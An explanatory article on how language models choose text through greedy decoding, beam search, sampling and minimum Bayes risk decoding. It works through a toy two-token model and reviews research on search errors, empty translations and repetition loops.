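# Greedy decoding and beam search in language models: when search helps, and whether people think that way

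## What do greedy decoding, beam search and sampling do?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A separate, much simpler procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose a continuation, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the text ends. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable continuation. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and drops the least probable ones as it goes. Sampling picks a continuation at random in proportion to the probabilities. The same model can produce quite different texts depending on the decoding procedure.

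Beam search also looks a little like the way a person weighs several ways of finishing a sentence, or of solving a problem, before choosing one. Whether people actually do this is a question for psychology. It is separate from the engineering question of whether beam search improves a language model's output, because a procedure can be useful without resembling thought. Answering either question requires knowing exactly what the procedures compute.

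### Tokens and their probabilities

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are roughly words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can emit, typically has tens of thousands of members, including a special marker that ends the text.

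Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after the text "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. Once "all" is added, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has 0.77. Each choice changes later distributions, so choosing well can require search.

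The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The sequence probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) builds its mathematical account of language models on this factorisation. The complete text with the highest sequence probability is called the mode.

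A toy model writes texts of exactly two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 or C with 0.25. After A, the second token is x (0.5), y (0.3) or z (0.2). After B it is x (0.6) or y (0.4), and after C it is always y. That makes six possible texts.

| Text | Calculation | Sequence probability | Total surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.40 × 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Ay | 0.40 × 0.3 | 0.12 | 3.06 |
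| Az | 0.40 × 0.2 | 0.08 | 3.64 |
| Bx | 0.35 × 0.6 | 0.21 | 2.25 |
| By | 0.35 × 0.4 | 0.14 | 2.84 |
| Cy | 0.25 × 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The mode is Cy, although C is the least probable way to begin.

The last column uses logarithms. A product of hundreds of probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This doesn't change the ranking, since a higher product always means a higher sum of logarithms. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is zero for a token that is certain, one bit for a token with probability 1/2, and two bits for 1/4. The most probable text is therefore the one with the least total surprisal. C has a surprisal of 2 bits, against 1.32 for A, but the y that follows C adds none.

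### Greedy decoding and exhaustive search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises it. In the toy model it picks A, then x, and returns Ax, which has a sequence probability of 0.20, though two other texts are more probable. It picks A without considering what follows. A's probability of 0.40 is split among three continuations, while all of C's 0.25 goes to a single text. Failing to return the most probable text, the mode, is a search error.

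Greedy decoding is crude, but *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes it as widely used, pointing to Google's report on its Gemini models and to the standard programming interfaces for language models. In theory, it returns the same text every time for the same model and prompt.

Exhaustive search would avoid every search error. It computes the probability of every complete text and returns the most probable one, so in the toy model it finds Cy. Real models have too many possible texts for this. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ texts of only ten tokens. Some methods can rule out many texts without examining each one, but *Generation*, a 2023 chapter of university lecture notes on language processing, notes that finding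 the most probable text is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps $k$ partial texts at a time, where $k$ is a fixed number called the beam width. At each step it extends every partial text by every possible token, ranks all the results together, and keeps the best $k$.

```
beam ← [empty text with score 0]
finished ← [ ]
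while finished holds fewer than k texts:
    candidates ← [ ]
    for each text in beam:
        for each token v in the vocabulary:
            add (text + v) to candidates,
                with score(text) + log P(v | prompt, text)
    best ← the k candidates with the highest scores
    move texts in best that end with the end marker to finished
    beam ← the rest of best
return the text in finished with the highest score
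```

In the toy model, beam search with $k = 2$ first considers A (0.40), B (0.35) and C (0.25), and keeps A and B. These have five extensions: Ax (0.20), Ay (0.12), Az (0.08), Bx (0.21) and By (0.14). The search keeps the best two, Bx and Ax, and returns Bx. Bx is more probable than the greedy result, Ax, by 0.01, but it isn't the mode. The mode is Cy, which the search can't reach because it dropped C at the first step. With $k = 3$, the search keeps all three first tokens and finds Cy. With $k = 1$, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

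A wider beam usually finds a text at least as probable as a narrower one does, but this isn't guaranteed. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) give a small example where a beam of width 2 finds a less probable text than greedy decoding. This can happen when two extensions of the second most probable token fill both places in the beam, so the search drops the partial text that greedy decoding would have followed, and the two extensions turn out to have only improbable continuations. The notes suggest running the search at every width up to some maximum and keeping the most probable result, which takes no more memory than the widest run alone.

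Published versions also differ in how they handle a text that has ended while others are still growing. The pseudocode above follows *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), which sets finished texts aside and stops the search once there are $k$ of them. In *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016), each finished text uses up a place, so the beam narrows until no places remain. *Generation* keeps finished texts in the beam, where longer ones can still displace them. All three are called beam search, but they can return different texts from the same model.

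### Sampling and temperature

Sampling draws each token at random according to the next-token distribution. In the toy model, it starts with A 40% of the time. Over many runs, it returns each complete text at a rate equal to that text's sequence probability. The most frequent text, Cy, appears in only 25% of runs, followed by Bx in 21%, Ax in 20%, and so on down to Az in 8%.

As Baptista and colleagues note, sampling one token at a time produces whole texts with exactly the probabilities the model assigns them. This makes it easy to sample from a distribution over $10^{40}$ texts, although finding its mode, the most probable text, is in general very hard.

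Temperature adjusts how random the draws are. The model gives each token a raw score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before that conversion is equivalent to raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so they add up to 1. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the toy model's first-token probabilities sharpen from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. At $T = 2$ they flatten to about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

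Lowering the temperature makes the most probable *tokens* more frequent, but not necessarily the most probable *text*. If both steps of the toy model run at $T = 0.5$, the share of Ax rises from 20% to about 31%, while the share of Cy falls from 25% to about 18%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling converges on the greedy text, here Ax, with all its search errors, rather than on the mode.

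Two common variants of sampling cut off the improbable end of the distribution before drawing a token. They do this because softmax never gives a token zero probability, and thousands of very unlikely tokens can together have a real chance of being drawn. Top-k sampling draws only from a fixed number of the most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to beam width). Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total $p$, so the set grows when the distribution is flat and shrinks when one token dominates. With $p = 0.7$, the toy model would choose its first token only from A and B, so it could never produce Cy.

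### From speech recognition to translation

Beam search is decades older than neural language models. It came out of a five-year American research programme, begun in 1971, that aimed to build a machine that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Carnegie-Mellon University built several systems for the programme, including Dragon, which compared the sound with every path through a network of permitted sentences. Dragon was sure to find the best-matching path, but was slow. An earlier system, Hearsay-I, pursued whichever guess looked best at the moment. It ran faster than Dragon but made more mistakes.

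Harpy combined features of both, and the university first demonstrated it in September 1976. Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes it as searching "only a few 'best'" paths in parallel. Reddy (1977), in *Multi-system approach to speech understanding*, called the technique both the "locus model of search" and beam search. Reddy reported that on a task with 1,011 words, Harpy got 3% of words wrong and misunderstood 5% of sentences, and that its rival Hearsay-II was between 2 and 20 times slower. These figures do not isolate the effect of the search method, because Harpy also differed from its predecessors in how it divided up the sound and compressed its network. Reddy did, however, consider the search instrumental in Harpy's success.

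Harpy kept every path whose score came within a set distance of the best one, so its beam was wide when the sound was ambiguous and narrow when it was clear. Machine translation adopted both this method and fixed-width pruning. In lecture slides on the statistical translation systems of the time, Koehn (2006) listed histogram pruning, which keeps a fixed number of partial translations, and threshold pruning, which keeps those with scores close to the best, and marked both as risky. He marked a third shortcut as risk-free. If two partial translations cover the same source words and agree in everything the model will consult later, the program can safely discard the lower-scoring one, because any continuation would affect both scores equally.

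That shortcut doesn't work for modern language models, because their next-token distribution depends on the entire text so far. Two different partial texts are never guaranteed to have the same probabilities for what follows, so beam search might discard the one that would have led to the best result. Neural translation systems still adopted the fixed-width version. *Generation* gives 4 as a typical width.

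### What the procedures cost

One run of the model gives the whole next-token distribution, so greedy decoding and sampling need one run per token. Beam search needs one run per token for each text it keeps, so a beam of width $k$ takes about $k$ times as many runs. Generating ten tokens takes 10 runs with greedy decoding and just under 40 with a beam of width 4.

Memory use grows in the same way. To avoid repeating computation, models store intermediate results for every token already in the text in a key-value cache, and each partial text in the beam needs its own. *DRetHTR* (2026), a paper on handwriting recognition, notes that this cache grows with both the length of the text and the width of the beam, and that the program must also rearrange it after every round of pruning. Much of the content is duplicated because the surviving texts often share a beginning. *Efficient Beam Search for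 Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding* (2025) proposes storing the shared tokens once, in a branching structure. General-purpose serving software does not always exploit the overlap. *Optimize the Cob, Then the Kernel* (2026) describes how the widely used program vLLM handles each beam as a separate request with its own block of memory, which becomes a serious burden when beams are very wide.

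Beam search with $k$ beams can take much less than $k$ times as long as greedy decoding. When generating a single text, a graphics chip spends most of each run fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can process a few more texts with the same fetch. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) measured this with a model of 8 billion parameters. A beam of about 2 added almost no time on Nvidia's H100 chip, and a beam of about 4 added almost none on the newer B200. Beyond that, each additional beam added roughly 0.005 seconds to a run, compared with over 0.02 seconds for a run with one text. The model was a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right, so the exact numbers may not transfer to ordinary models, but both kinds share the memory bottleneck. A provider that already fills its chips with many users' requests has less idle capacity, so the slowdown there would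 be closer to $k$ times.

Beam search also interferes with streaming, which means showing users each token as soon as it is generated. With greedy decoding or sampling, a token is final as soon as it is chosen. In the toy model with $k = 2$, A ranks first after the first step but Bx ranks first after the second, so a program that had already displayed A would have to remove it. The program can safely show only the opening tokens shared by all the competing texts, and there may be none.

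### Five features of beam search

Beam search keeps $k$ texts whether the next token is easy or hard to predict, unlike Harpy, whose width varied. In the toy model, a rule that kept every first token at least half as probable as the best one would have kept C, and the search would have found Cy.

Beam search adds one token to every surviving text before it adds a second to any of them. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) describes a general scheme with adjustable settings that can produce greedy search, beam search or best-first search. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial text, whatever its length, and may leave the others unextended.

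Beam search compares unfinished texts with the same number of tokens. An extra token can never raise a text's probability and nearly always lowers it, so a three-token beginning would have an unearned advantage over a ten-token one. Ten tokens of one text may still convey more than ten of another. Speech recognition systems can make a firmer comparison, between candidates that account for the same stretch of sound. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) distinguishes systems that do this, by pruning after every slice of sound, from systems that prune after every output token, as language models do. Finished texts can differ in length, so many programs divide each one's final log-probability by some power of its length. This helps long texts, because log-probabilities are negative and dividing them by a larger number brings them closer to zero. *Dive into Deep Learning* mistakenly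 describes the adjustment as a penalty on long texts.

Beam search does not return to what it has pruned, so C stays pruned however badly the continuations of A and B turn out. Some variants do backtrack, and given enough time, some of those are certain to find the best text. But Reddy saw the lack of backtracking as part of the method's appeal because it limited the amount of work.

Finally, the score is only the probability of the tokens chosen so far, with no estimate of what is still to come. The classic algorithm A* adds such an estimate, and with a good one C would have survived the first step. The score also reflects whether a text is true, useful or well written only as far as the model's probabilities do. When the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one, that is a model error, and searching for more probable text won't correct it. The mode itself may be a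 bad text, in which case a wider beam makes the search more likely to find it.

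## Is the most probable text the right thing to look for?

Whether decoding should find the mode, as the term "search error" implies, depends on what counts as a mistake. Statisticians define this with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each pair of output and correct answer. The best output is the one with the lowest average penalty, where each possible correct answer is weighted by its probability.

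Suppose a source produces texts with exactly the toy model's six probabilities, Cy 25% of the time, Bx 21% of the time, and so on, and we have to guess its next text. If a guess earns credit only when both tokens are right, the best guess is the mode, Cy. If each position earns credit separately, the best guess is Ay, even though its probability is only 0.12. The most probable first token is A, at 0.40. The most probable second token is y, which ends three of the six texts, with a total probability of 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.25 = 0.51. Guessing Ay therefore gets 0.40 + 0.51 = 0.91 positions right on average, more than any other guess.

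| Guess | Chance that the whole text is right | Expected number of correct positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cy (the mode) | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Bx (beam search, k = 2) | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Ax (greedy decoding) | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Ay | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| A random sample | 0.19 | 0.78 |

Scoring by position can favour a text that the source never produces. If a source produces Ax 40% of the time, By 30% and Cy 30%, the best guess is again Ay, with an expected 1.0 correct positions, even though Ay never occurs. The choice between the two kinds of scoring comes up in practice. Reddy, for example, reported both the share of words Harpy got wrong and the share of sentences it misunderstood, and a change that improves one figure can worsen the other.

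A third possible aim is to produce texts at the same rates as the source. A procedure that always returns Cy is right more often than any other, but it never produces the other five texts, which make up 75% of what the source writes. Sampling produces all six at the right rates. The usual loss function for this aim is cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the source's texts under the decoding procedure's probabilities. Sampling from the toy model gives a cross-entropy of 2.49 bits, the lowest any procedure can reach. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 2.56 bits. Always returning Cy makes it infinite, because that procedure gives the other texts a probability of zero.

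### What a perfect model leaves unsolved

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, worked out in general which decoding procedures suit which goals. They assumed that training brings the model's next-token distributions closer and closer to those of the true source, so any loss left over is due to decoding. They call a procedure consistent for a loss function if, under this assumption, its expected loss approaches the lowest that any method could achieve.

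For correctness they used a family of loss functions that covers both kinds of scoring in the table. It slides a window of $N$ tokens along a text of length $L$ and counts the windows in which the output $\hat y$ differs from the right text $y$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{number of starting points } j \le L-N+1 \text{ with } (\hat y_j, \dots, \hat y_{j+N-1}) \neq (y_j, \dots, y_{j+N-1}).$$

With $N = 1$, this counts wrong positions. With $N = L$, a single window covers the whole text, which is either right or wrong. Values in between serve as proxies for measures such as BLEU, a translation score based on matching runs of words. The best output is the text whose windows have the highest total probability. For Ay, that total is 0.40 + 0.51.

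Trauger and Tewari proved that, for imitation, sampling at temperature 1 is consistent for every source. Sampling at any other temperature is consistent only if the source's choices are all equally likely or all certain. For correctness, randomness cannot help, because a procedure with any chance of returning a less than optimal text is not optimal. Apart from trivial sources, no procedure is best for both goals, and low-temperature sampling, a common compromise, is best for neither. Low-temperature sampling is easier to defend for real models, which may give too much probability to poor tokens. The theory assumes a perfect model, so it does not cover that case.

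Even when the mode is the right target, it can be hard to find. Trauger and Tewari showed that no polynomial-time procedure, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the text's length, is optimal for every source when the goal is a correct sequence. Their proof uses a source for which every next token is equally likely. Suppose a procedure has not yet looked up the probabilities of two tokens that could follow the same beginning. One might be more probable than the other and might lead to a better text than any found so far, so the procedure's answer isn't guaranteed to be right. Ruling this out everywhere takes at least $|V|^L - 1$ look-ups, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $L$ is the length of the text. With 10,000 tokens and texts of length ten, that is about $10^{40}$. One run of a real model returns 10,000 of these probabilities at once, so about $10^{36}$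 runs would still be needed.

This complements the older result that finding the most probable text is NP-hard. NP-hard problems would have fast solutions if P equalled NP, but the new bound would still hold because it counts look-ups. The bound assumes that the procedure can learn about the model only by looking up its probabilities, and it describes the worst case. The search can be short when one text dominates. It can stop once it finds a complete text with a probability above 0.5, because no other text can be more probable.

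Looking a few tokens ahead doesn't reliably help either. Trauger and Tewari studied a generalisation of greedy decoding that picks the most probable run of the next $K$ tokens, keeps the first $T$ of them and repeats. With $K = 2$ it finds Cy in the toy model. But for every pair of $K$ values short of the full text, they constructed an example where the larger value does worse than the smaller one. In a small version of their construction, with rounded numbers, a source writes 000 with probability 0.41, 011 with 0.10, 110 with 0.24 and 111 with 0.25. Greedy decoding starts with 0, which leads 1 by 0.51 to 0.49, and returns 000, the mode. A procedure that looks two tokens ahead prefers 11, at 0.49, to 00, at 0.41, and returns 111, which has a probability of only 0.25. The probability of 11 is high because it covers two texts, and A misleads greedy decoding in the same way in the toy model.

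To see how often such failures occur, Trauger and Tewari generated random Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. They made 200 chains for each setting, with vocabularies and texts of up to eight tokens, and found the best output by checking every possible text (up to about 16 million). With scoring by position, look-ahead decoding did poorly at every text length. Even for short texts from sharply peaked chains, it missed the best output about 10% of the time. It did better when the scoring required the whole text to be right.

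Chains this small are a poor guide to language, and the failures don't show that finding the mode was hard. If two partial texts in a Markov chain end in the same token, a given continuation has the same probability after either one. Koehn's risk-free shortcut, which can't be used with modern language models, would therefore have found the mode of each chain quickly and exactly.

### Can look-ahead improve a perfect predictor?

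A 2020 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI safety, included an argument that look-ahead is pointless for a good enough model. The discussion began with a post suggesting that a language model could predict text better by learning to do something like beam search. Its example was a rhyming poem about cheeses that has reached the words "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but that is very hard to rhyme, so a program that looked ahead might prefer "marigold".

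David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who posts there as capybaralet, objected that a model trained on next-token prediction should simply match the true probability of each token given the text so far, and that this probability already reflects every possible future. In symbols,

$$P(y_1) = \sum_{y_2,\dots,y_n} P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n).$$

In the toy model, A's 0.40 is the sum of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the probabilities of the three texts that begin with A. If poets avoid "orange" because it is hard to rhyme, a perfect predictor already gives it a suitably low probability. Krueger appealed to conservation of expected evidence, the rule that what one believes now equals the average of what one would believe after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Imagining the possible futures therefore can't change a perfect predictor's probabilities. Another participant,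 nostalgebraist, said that the facts about the future are already "priced in", and added that predictions of text, like weather forecasts, get worse so quickly with distance that little can be predicted far ahead anyway.

The argument is correct for sampling, because sampling from the true next-token distributions reproduces the source exactly. Look-ahead can't improve on that and can make the result worse. In the toy model, beam search with $k = 2$ ends with two sequences, Bx with probability 0.21 and Ax with probability 0.20. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives first-token probabilities of 51% for B, 49% for A and 0% for C, while the true probabilities are 35%, 40% and 25%.

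A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it, whereas the mode is the single most probable text. In the toy model, A is the most probable first token, but the mode begins with C. A perfect predictor gives the sums without any search, but finding the mode still takes computation, which is why Trauger and Tewari could prove their hardness result for a model with no errors.

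The argument also fails when the goal is something other than prediction. A perfect predictor of amateur chess games would give high probabilities to the blunders amateurs make. A player who wants to win can gain from looking ahead, because the best move may be one that amateurs rarely find.

John_Maxwell, who wrote the opening post, agreed in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies* that nothing could improve a perfect predictor, but replied that the post was about models in training, whose predictions can still improve. That is true of every real model, but imperfection alone doesn't make look-ahead useful. Whether or not a model is accurate, its probabilities for what follows a given token add up to 1. A program that added up the probabilities of every sequence starting with A in the toy model would therefore get 0.40, the probability the model already gave A, even if the source wrote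 A half the time.

Look-ahead can change a prediction only by weighting possible continuations differently from the model. Beam search does this by favouring tokens whose continuations are concentrated, like those of C. After "marigold", one or two rhymes might take most of the probability, while after "orange" it might be spread over many awkward endings. Favouring "marigold" for this reason can improve the prediction if the model underrated it, but makes the prediction worse if the model had it right. The opening post proposed testing which happens more often by blending the first tokens found by beam search into a model's predictions and checking whether real text becomes more probable. Krueger granted that a network might approximate such a search internally to compute its next-token distribution, but that concerns how networks work, not decoding.

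### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Even when correctness is the goal, requiring an exact match can be too strict, because most things can be said in several ways. Suppose a model answering a question gives six wordings of "yes" a probability of 0.10 each, and one wording of "no" a probability of 0.40. The most probable text is "no", although the total probability of "yes" is 0.60.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding deals with this by choosing the text that is most similar, on average, to the texts the model might produce:

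$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)\, u(y, y').$$

Here $u(y, y')$ measures how similar two texts are. If $u$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the formula returns the mode. If $u$ counts matching positions, it returns Ay in the toy model. If $u$ is 1 whenever two answers have the same meaning, each wording of "yes" scores 0.60 and "no" scores 0.40. Majority voting over sampled answers works on the same principle, and *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) interprets other modern generation techniques the same way.

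A program can't sum over every possible text, so it draws samples and uses them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer. It compares each sample with all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 1,024 samples require about a million. The result also depends on which samples it draws. Ay has about a 72% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples from the toy model.

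Researchers applied the rule to speech recognition in 2000 and to translation in 2004, well before neural translation. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued for bringing it back. At the time, researchers had found that neural translations tended to be too short, that wider beams often made them worse, and that the mode was in many cases empty. Many blamed the models or their training. Eikema and Aziz pointed out that nearly all the evidence came from beam search, and argued that searching for the mode was at least partly responsible.

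They trained models to translate English to and from German, Sinhala and Nepali. For sentences kept out of training, they compared human translations, random samples from the model, and the output of beam search. The samples were close to the human translations in length, and usually in word choice and order. Beam search usually gave shorter translations, and on nearly every measure its output resembled the training data least. The models had therefore learned roughly the right length, and the shortening came from beam search.

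Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On average these covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair, and less for sentences unlike the training data. With so much probability outside the samples, they considered the mode "essentially arbitrary". They also noted that the translations beam search finds are rare under the model, but this proves little by itself, because when probability is spread this thinly, every individual translation is rare, including the one that minimum Bayes risk decoding selects. The difference in length is better evidence against the mode, because it shows that highly probable translations can be unrepresentative of the rest.

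A model's samples can be good on the whole while any one of them is a poor translation, and Eikema and Aziz did not expect a single random sample to beat beam search. They described the results of their approximation to minimum Bayes risk decoding as competitive, and it did especially well where the model was more uncertain.

Their case relies on the model's whole distribution being trustworthy, and it often isn't. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation* and similar work on translation have to deal with label smoothing, a common training technique that raises the probability of rare tokens.

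*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) left plain sampling out of its comparison. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, it drew 256 candidates per sentence, excluding every token with a probability below 0.02.

Recent papers differ on whether minimum Bayes risk decoding beats beam search in translation. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, write that it and related methods produce translations closer to human preferences than greedy decoding or beam search do, citing 2022 experiments by Fernandes and colleagues. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses beam search, citing common practice and a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues that found it the best choice for translation with large language models.

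The answer may well vary from sentence to sentence. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated 1,024 candidate translations for each of 960 English sentences, into Spanish, Russian and German, using four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how quality rose with the number of candidates. For one of the models, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible improvement by 128 candidates, while the others were still improving.

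The best predictor of a sentence's total improvement was how flat the next-token distributions were along its greedy translation. For minimum Bayes risk decoding, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Sentence length predicted little. This fits Eikema and Aziz's finding that the method helps most when the model is uncertain. But the measured gains probably overstate its benefit, because Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used the same automatic metric, COMET-22, to select the translations and to grade them. When they selected translations with a different metric, which scored each candidate on its own, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

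The method also takes a lot of compute. With 1,024 candidates, it generates about 200 times as many texts as a beam search of width 5, and then makes the million comparisons.

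## Why does searching harder for probable text often make it worse?

Researchers knew by 2017 that wide beams often made neural machine translation (NMT) worse, but they didn't know how often beam search missed the mode, the model's most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne's *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) presented a way to find the mode without checking every possible translation.

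Their method works because an extra token can only lower a text's probability. It first runs beam search and records the probability of the result. It then searches depth-first, following one beginning as far as possible before trying another, and abandons any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete text so far. In the toy model, beam search with $k = 2$ finds Bx, which has probability 0.21. The exact search then tries A, whose three texts are all less probable than Bx, and B, whose most probable text is Bx itself. Finally it tries C, which has probability 0.25, so it continues and finds the mode, Cy. If C's probability had been 0.20, the search could have skipped every text beginning with C.

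Stahlberg and Byrne used this method to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German with a standard model. They graded the results from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's runs of one to four words also occur in a human translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short overall.

| Decoding | BLEU | Length relative to human translations | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
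|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Exact search always found the model's most probable output, but its translations were nearly worthless. For 51.8% of the sentences, that output was an empty translation containing only the end marker. Beam search did well only because it usually missed the most probable output. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made it ten times slower and reduced the share of sentences with such misses only to 53.6%.

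A larger model, built for a translation competition, still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences. This happened most often with long sentences, and with the standard model it happened for nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

### The bias towards short texts

An empty translation has an advantage because it consists of a single token. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) give an example in *MAP's not dead yet* (MAP, for maximum a posteriori, is a technical name for seeking the mode). Given a headline about a bombing in Thailand, a Chinese-English model assigns the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of exactly twelve tokens, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", gets about 1 in 15,000. No single translation is more probable than the empty one, even though sampling would almost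 never produce it.

A narrow beam avoids the empty translation more or less by accident. At the first step, the end marker's probability of 1 in 2,700 is rarely high enough to put it among the ten best options, but a beam of several hundred may well include it. If the program keeps finished texts in the beam, the empty translation stays at 1 in 2,700 while the unfinished translations become less probable with every token, until the empty one ranks first. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, found that an English-French model's BLEU score fell from 36.4 at a beam width of 5 to 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500.

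The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its length. Stahlberg and Byrne adapted their exact search to find the best translation under this score. The search took much longer, so they reported results for only 48.3% of the test sentences. On these, exact search without normalisation scored 27.2 BLEU and produced translations about three quarters of the right length. With normalisation, it scored 36.4 and the translations were close to the right length. Ordinary beam search with a width of 10 and no normalisation still scored slightly higher, at 37.0. They concluded that normalisation corrects the length of the translations but does not fix the model.

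They also tried requiring each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, but many still came out less than half as long. When they instead required exactly the length that beam search had chosen, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0, so beam search's remaining errors did no measurable harm.

How often the mode is empty depends heavily on training. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that the mode was empty for 64.7% of sentences with a standard English-German model. The figure was 34.9% without label smoothing, which raises the probability of rare tokens, including an end marker at the start of a translation. When the researchers instead added machine translations of the training sentences to the training data, it was only 0.9%. The three models scored similarly with beam search, at 27.2, 26.8 and 28.1 BLEU.

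Empty modes are therefore avoidable, at least in translation, but removing them does not make probability a reliable guide to quality. Yan and colleagues extended the exact search to find each sentence's ten most probable translations. Their models ranked random samples by quality clearly better than chance, but ranked these ten only about as well as chance. A thorough search ends up among these most probable translations, where probability did not separate good from bad.

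### Repetition in open-ended writing

A source sentence limits what a translation can reasonably say, but a story can continue in many ways. In open-ended writing, searching for probable text produces repetition and text that ends too soon. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. At widths of 64 and above, the output ended immediately.

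Holtzman and colleagues then generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, starting from the openings of real web pages. They reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. The table shows that average instead. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Text | Average surprisal per token (bits) | Passages ending in a loop |
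|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.6 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.6 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, k = 16 | 0.6 | 28.94% |
| Sampling | 4.5 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 3.7 | 0.36% |

Wider beams led to less looping, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to the passages being shorter. The model assigned human text a far lower probability per token than it assigned beam search's output. Beam search had not missed better text that the model also rated as more probable, so Holtzman and colleagues ruled out search errors as the cause. They conjectured that the mismatch is inherent in language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so don't write the most predictable text. If so, larger models trained in the same way would not solve the problem.

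Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues measured how the quality of text changes with its probability in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations whose probabilities under GPT-2 varied widely. Average ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, or 2.8 bits per token, and then fell. They called this decline the likelihood trap. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while a more probable one, at −14, mostly repeated the opening. Every continuation had 30 tokens, so the bias towards short texts can't explain the drop.

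Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the rising part of the curve. Their sampler favoured texts with a high sequence probability but discarded any beyond the turning point, which excluded less than 0.5% of the model's own samples. It still did poorly compared with methods that adjust one token at a time, so discarding those texts was not enough to make sequence probability a good target.

### How loops become probable

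Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including randomly generated ones. Suppose a ten-token phrase has a total surprisal of 36 bits the first time, 10 the second, 3 the third and 1 each time after that. Twenty copies then total 66 bits, while ordinary human text of the same length, at 3.6 bits per token, totals 720. A search for the lowest total surprisal will therefore choose the loop.

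Greedy decoding gets stuck in loops because, once a phrase has occurred a few times, the token that continues it is the most probable one at every step. Sampling can escape because it sometimes picks a different token.

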